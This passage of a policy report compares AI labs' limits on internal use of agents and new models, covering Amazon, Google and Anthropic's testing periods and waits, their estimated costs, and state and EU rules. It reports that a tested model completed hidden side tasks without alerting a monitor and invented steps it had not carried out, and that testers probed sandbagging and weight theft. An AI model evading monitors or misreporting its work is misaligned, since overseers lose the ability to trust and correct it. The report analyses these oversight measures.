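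Amazon relented and allowed access to Claude Code from May 12, with Codex to follow, according to Mobaxterm's *10 Key Takeaways from Amazon's Developer Rebellion and AI Tool Expansion* (2026). That was three months after the complaints became public and about six months after the November memo. The thread must have predated the news report about it, so permission came somewhat more than three months after the demand. Amazon still claimed that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

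Three months is a long delay when labs replace their models every few months, though most changes to security policy at a company with tens of thousands of developers take longer. The campaign probably succeeded partly because the rule embarrassed Amazon in front of customers. Researchers who want an agent to read a restricted dataset can't apply that kind of pressure.

### Google's rationing of Agent Smith

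By March 28, 2026, Google had restricted access to its internal agent, Agent Smith, to manage staff demand, according to Shopifreaks' *Google’s internal AI coding agent “Agent Smith” became so popular* (2026). The agent, launched in early 2026, plans and carries out longer pieces of work than the company's earlier coding assistants. It works in the background, and employees can give it instructions from their phones. Briefly's *Google employees have a new AI tool called 'Agent Smith'* adds that it can operate various internal tools.

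A petition could not have removed this limit quickly, because Google had to find more computing power for the agent or take it from something else, and chips were already scarce at every lab. Google's cap on Meta's use of Gemini suggests that its customers and staff were competing for the same machines. At Amazon, by contrast, a manager could approve Claude Code by changing a document.

| Company | Main reason for the limit | Dates | Time from demand to permission |
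|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rivals' contract terms | Rival tools opened late 2025; limits reported June 2026 | No reported end to the limits |
| Amazon | Security, compliance and support for Kiro | Complaints public February 12, 2026; access from May 12 | A little over three months |
| Google | Too little capacity | Restricted by March 28, 2026 | No reported end to the limits |

Only Amazon's case has both a start and an end, so the three cases don't show the typical length of a delay. They suggest that the cause of a limit affects how long it lasts, because a company can change its own policy within months but cannot rewrite a rival's contract.

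### A day of checks before first use

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, it also required 24 hours of alignment testing before the model could work in internal agent tools such as Claude Code. The model's abilities had grown so much during training that Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems. The first early version passed, and staff got access to it on February 24, 2026.

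During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Research leaders reviewed the combined recommendation before they lifted the block.

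The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also draws attention to this gap between testing and use.

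Anthropic's usual behavioral audit can miss rare behaviors partly because it runs only 2,300 test sessions per model. If a behavior occurs in one session out of 10,000, the audit has about a 21% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 sessions. Anthropic also found that its automated tester was poor at simulating very long jobs, the kind Anthropic was most worried about.

A longer wait would therefore help only if the lab used the time to run many more tests, or more realistic ones. Keeping a model away from staff also delays the discovery of problems that appear only in ordinary work. A lab could look for these problems early, with less risk, by giving staff the new model with narrow permissions, for example without access to the research cluster. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour check for later models and to test them more often inside the real agent software.

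### Fourteen days at Anthropic, sixty to ninety in law

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer but narrower wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) commits the company not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that aims to make future models more capable, during the first 14 days after training it. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), safety and security staff can use the model from the start, and Amodei presents the wait as an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen it later.

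Amodei wants the law to require much more, with an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait, which would give people some time to study each model. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

The 14-day rule is harder to enforce than the 24-hour check because it depends on the purpose of the work. If an engineer uses the new model to repair the software that schedules training jobs, the repair helps both safety and capabilities experiments. A lab can block a model from its agent tools with a single setting, but to enforce the 14-day rule it has to judge what each project is for.

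The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. Anthropic staff used early versions of Mythos Preview during its development. If researchers may use early versions of the next model in the same way, a wait that begins after training withholds only the last improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would cover these early versions. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance if a lab needed a corrected model to stop a harmful one.

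### What a wait costs

During a wait the lab keeps working with its previous model, so it loses only the difference between the two. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster than its predecessor. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken them 14/1.1, or about 12.7 days, with the new one. The wait has cost them about 1.3 days. In general, a wait of W days costs

W × g / (1 + g)

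days of progress, where g is the gain in research speed from the new model.

| Gain from the new model (g) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The 10% is an assumption, and the true gain may be higher. In METR's experiment on a fixed task, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Under Tadepalli's formula, that much extra labor would speed up research by about 38%, so a 14-day delay would set research back by about four days and a 90-day delay by about 25. The 38% is probably too high for a single release, because Opus 4.6 was not Fable 5's immediate predecessor and the task suited agents well.

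The delays from successive waits add up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If labs kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

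If each new model sped up research by 10%, a lab would have to go through 23 waits of 60 days to be delayed by 126 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, a little over four waits would be enough. The forecasts cover a later period, in which the forecasters expect each new model to add far more to research than current ones do, so they are consistent with the small figures in the top row of the table.

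### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work first. The postponement doesn't limit how staff use existing models. The AI Futures Project modeled its effect separately and estimated that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, and the training run can presumably use the findings.

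*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgments can be right, since Anthropic may lose customers and its place in the race if a model arrives six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when anyone builds a dangerous system.

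### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

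None of this determines what an agent may access, but SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, failing to observe it could violate state law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks general and to describe new restrictions as experiments.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might also have limited some internal use. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53, though developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws require assessment and reporting but let companies make their own decisions about access.

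The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, and to take security measures against theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The code lists sandboxes, which limit an agent's access, among these measures, but it sets no waiting period and does not reserve any research decision for people. Its force is also less certain for a model used only inside the company, because most of the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market.

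All three sets of rules concern very large harms. Anthropic's compliance framework gives more than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage, as examples of catastrophic harm. An agent that deleted a colleague's training run would do far less harm than that. The law therefore doesn't cover most of the permissions that affect an agent's daily work, and labs can widen those permissions without telling anyone.

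Amodei's proposed legislation would change this by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally. The government could block either step. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from liability.

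### The dispute over a mandatory wait

The main argument for a law is that a lab that waits alone falls behind. With a 10% gain per model, a 60-day wait sets a lab back 5.5 days each time, so after ten models it is almost two months behind a rival that never waited. If every lab waits, none loses its place. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites this kind of pressure as the reason for the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90. A lab that counts only its own losses will also choose too short a wait.

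David Sacks, a White House adviser, rejects the idea that labs need the government's help to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that companies don't need Washington's permission. Anthropic has since shown that a lab can act alone, but the wait it adopted is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends for everyone. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about competition.

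Sacks has also called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion that the big labs want rules that would keep out new competitors.

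The charge is weak against the waiting period, which applies only to a company that has just trained a frontier model. A start-up without one loses nothing and may even catch up a little. The charge is stronger against the plan's mandatory audits and resident evaluators, which cost a small company roughly as much as a large one and could discourage a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, reduces this problem but does not remove it. The leading labs' contracts also protect them more directly against challengers, as Meta's engineers have found.

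Other critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would gain a total of 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to cause a catastrophe should stop whether or not its rivals do. Gould and Bostock object that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, while Amodei hoped in his first essay to gain a year or two.

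Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with caps on the computing power that labs may use for AI research. Lifland also expects that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

The AI Futures Project has also suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research. Suppose a lab produces a new model every two months and each one makes research 10% faster. A two-month wait would keep the lab's agents one model behind and slow research to about 91% of full speed, while a nine-month wait would keep them four or five models behind and slow it to about 65%. A lab could tolerate the smaller loss, but the larger one would give it a strong reason to evade the rule, or to insist that every competitor, including those in China,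 follow it too.
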